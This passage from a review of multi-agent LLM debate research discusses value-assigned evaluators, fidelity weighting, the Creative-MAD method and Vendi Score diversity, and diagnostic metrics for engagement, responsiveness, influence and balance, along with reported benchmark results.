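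Three of the evaluators had the same value, security. On child welfare, the one running on Gemma2-9B consistently voted for established methods, while the one on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela rightly takes this as further evidence that different models behave differently, but it also indicates that part of the spread doesn't come from differences in values. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that agents' final positions stayed close to the leanings of the underlying model.

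The single-model baseline has a related weakness. Only Mistral-7B was tested in all seven roles, and in the mixed team its reasoning was among the least faithful to its assigned value. The baseline may therefore show how badly one weak model plays seven roles. A fairer baseline would run each of the seven models alone in every role. Sela acknowledges that each model would also need to be tested on several values to tell whether the votes follow the model or the value, which could be done by rotating the models through the values.

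### Faithful evaluators and varied ones

Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score from 0 to 1 how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. Claude received the value's name and definition along with the evaluator's reasoning, but not the ranking or the debate. The scores were fairly stable when Claude repeated the scoring (a correlation of 0.88), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put the evaluators in mostly the same order. Each evaluator's ranking then counted in proportion to its score.

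On child welfare, this weighting lowered concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 percent, because some of the least faithful evaluators usually sided with the majority. On housing, it raised concentration from 22.9 to 26.6 percent. The evaluators for performance and risk tolerance usually voted for deregulation, and their average scores of 0.95 and 0.86 gave their two votes a combined weight of 1.81. The pragmatist and the evaluator for simplicity usually preferred other options, and their two votes had a combined weight of only 1.24.

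Sela calls this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity and recommends reporting results with and without the weights. This matters because the weights changed the overall winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. The scores also depend on how capable each model is. If Mistral-7B argues badly for pragmatism, the weighting makes pragmatism count for less, even though the designer could have assigned that value to a better model.

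The check also measures useful disagreement more directly. Sela listed pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance, and counted how often the two sides disagreed while both reasoned faithfully. In the mixed teams, this happened for 34.3 percent of the pairs on both child welfare and housing. Votes on housing were half as concentrated, so the wider spread of votes didn't come with more faithful disagreement. The figure is rough because half the pairs involve creativity, which had no evaluator of its own.

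### Better answers, less variety

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same creative tasks to see how much the results varied. Five agents wrote opening answers and revised them over two rounds of debate, and a judge then picked one final text. In the voting control, the judge picked from the five opening answers, because open-ended texts have no most frequent answer.

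They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which uses the same calculation as Yang and colleagues' $K^*$ but compares the final texts of five separate sessions, so it ranges from 1 to 5. A large language model scored quality. The next table shows how a team of models from five families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo) did at generating research ideas and at solving practical problems with a few household objects. Creative-MAD is their modified debate.

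| Method | Research ideas: quality | Research ideas: variety | Household objects: quality | Household objects: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Ordinary debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Creative-MAD | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

Debate among models from five families raised quality by 6.4 and 5.3 points but lowered variety on both tasks. On research ideas, the mixed team's answers were still more varied after debate than those chosen by votes among copies of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B, which had variety scores of 2.58 and 2.66. Mixing models therefore added more variety than debate removed.

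Debate used sixteen model calls and voting used six, so the quality gain comes from an unequal comparison. More opening answers alone might not close the gap, since picking from five Qwen answers instead of writing one raised quality by only 0.7 points. Revision might close it. Gemma scored 81.8 when it revised its research ideas alone and 82.5 through debate, although the judging model preferred the debated texts more often in direct comparisons.

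### Why debates end up with similar ideas

A loss of variety within sessions does not necessarily reduce variety across them. Suppose all the agents in a session copy one of their opening answers, picked at random. They end up unanimous, yet the final texts vary across sessions exactly as much as independent single answers would. This contradicts a proposition by Nguyen and colleagues, whose proof assumes without justification that agents who grow alike within each session also produce similar texts across sessions.

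Variety across sessions falls only if the agents drift towards the same kinds of idea every time. The debate prompt may encourage this, because it asks each agent to combine the best elements of the others' ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied more than 10,000 research proposals and found that ideas could become more varied during a session while the final proposals became less varied across sessions.

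Creative-MAD changes the usual debate in two ways. It gives each agent a fixed "cognitive lens", an instruction to think analytically, emotionally, critically, by analogy or practically. Each agent also reads only the two replies whose text is least similar to its own, instead of all four, which cuts the amount of text agents read by about 30 percent.

Most of the benefit remains when the two replies are picked at random rather than for being the most different. For Qwen3-8B on research ideas, variety was 2.47 in an ordinary debate, 2.88 with lenses and two random replies, and 3.04 with lenses and the two most different replies. Giving the agents occupations such as lawyer or historian raised it only to 2.58, the same as voting.

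In the mixed team, Creative-MAD lowered quality scores by 1.3 points on research ideas but did not lower them on household objects. With Qwen3-8B alone, it lowered scores on research ideas by 2.5 points. In a small human evaluation, annotators compared 40 pairs of text sets, with one annotator per pair. They judged the Creative-MAD set more varied in 35 pairs. They rated its quality higher in nine pairs, lower in ten and equal in 21.

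These averages include some bad failures. One Creative-MAD debate, asked how to carry an antique lamp using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, produced a meditation on the lamp's value and no way to carry it. Another, asked for a haiku, produced an essay about haiku. Such texts raise the Vendi Score because they differ from the rest, so anyone using a variety score also needs to check that each text does the task.

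The way agents work together can matter as much as their personas. In Chen and colleagues' study, groups of junior researchers working as equals had a Vendi Score of 8.08 over repeated sessions, while interdisciplinary groups of experts had 4.65. These scores cover more sessions than the earlier ones, so the two sets aren't comparable. The experts' proposals scored higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. When all agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones, so expertise alone doesn't explain the expert groups' lower Vendi Score.

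### Measuring a debate without an answer key

The share of debates that end in agreement is a poor measure of quality, partly because it depends on what the agents are asked last. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different people in an ethical dilemma reached full agreement in 6 percent of cases after three rounds of debate. When the agents instead proposed changes to a draft solution and then had to accept or reject a version that combined those changes, 95.1 percent of the debates ended in full agreement.

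Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure what happens during the debate instead. Each agent states its position on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and a language model scores how well it justifies each reply. They calculate four measures:

- Engagement is the average size of an agent's change of position, multiplied by the quality of its justification.
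- Responsiveness records how often an agent moves closer to the others' previous average, again giving more weight to well-justified moves.
- Influence asymmetry shows whether one agent dominates. An agent gains influence whenever another moves closer to its previous position.
- Balance shows whether agreement came gradually or all at once.

For influence asymmetry, let $p_a$ be agent $a$'s share of all the influence and $A$ the number of agents. Then

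$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The measure is 0 if three agents have equal influence, 0.42 if their shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent, and 1 if one agent has all the influence.

For balance, let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the total fall in the spread of positions, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in one round, $V$ the number of times the spread switches between growing and shrinking, and $T$ the number of rounds. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

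$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right).$$

Balance is 0.75 if the spread shrinks to nothing in four equal steps, and 0 if it collapses in one. But the full formula gives a perfect score of 1 if no agent moves, so balance should be reported with engagement to reveal stubborn agents.

The coat debate shows why these measures suit questions of value better than questions with a right answer. Asymmetry is 1 when C persuades A and B that the price is 192 euros, because C has all the influence, but only 0.37 when C gives in to the wrong majority, because A and B share the influence. The version of responsiveness for questions with fixed answers also gives the worse debate a higher score. It counts a switch only if the new answer has more support among the other agents than the old one, which is true of C's surrender but not of A's or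 B's correction. Pitre and colleagues accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. Their measures are for groups in which everyone should have an equal say.

### How well were the measures tested?

Pitre and colleagues first tested their measures by deliberately introducing faults into debates among GPT-4o agents playing US senators. Telling the agents never to change position lowered engagement by 81 percent, and letting one agent dominate lowered the score for evenly shared influence by 83 percent. Ignoring the other agents mainly lowered responsiveness, and agreeing early mainly lowered balance. The measures respond to the right faults, but the test is easy, because agents that never change position must score low on a measure of how much positions change.

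People then compared pairs of debates, 60 pairs about politics and 60 about city planning, with agents based on interviews with people involved in planning in Miami. Three annotators judged each pair. The combined measures picked the debate most annotators preferred in 70 to 75 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 63 percent for a language-model judge and 51 to 57 percent for consensus. The annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, so their preferences support the measures as summaries of those qualities but don't show that such debates lead to better policies.

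A third test used 100 MMLU-Pro questions, which have right answers. When the opening majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for debates with low scores. Some of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because changing answers raises the engagement score and a wrong majority usually has to change its answers to recover. Accuracy levelled off or fell when some scores became very high.

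On political questions, mixed-model debates had better balance than single-model ones (0.20 against 0.12) and slightly more engagement and responsiveness. But influence was somewhat less evenly shared, which could mean one model tended to lead the others. The agents were also less satisfied with the result, though this may be because a real conflict was left unresolved.

None of the four measures shows whether the agents still use the facts they started with. Wan and colleagues track this by splitting the background to an issue into short statements, giving each agent some of them, and checking which ones appear in later replies. After three rounds in which all agents read each other's replies, GPT-4.1 agents still mentioned about 32 percent of the important facts in news debates, while Qwen 3.5 agents mentioned about 72 percent. A fact can influence an agent's reply without appearing in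 it, so the missing facts may still have been used, but a planner who reads only the final replies won't see them.
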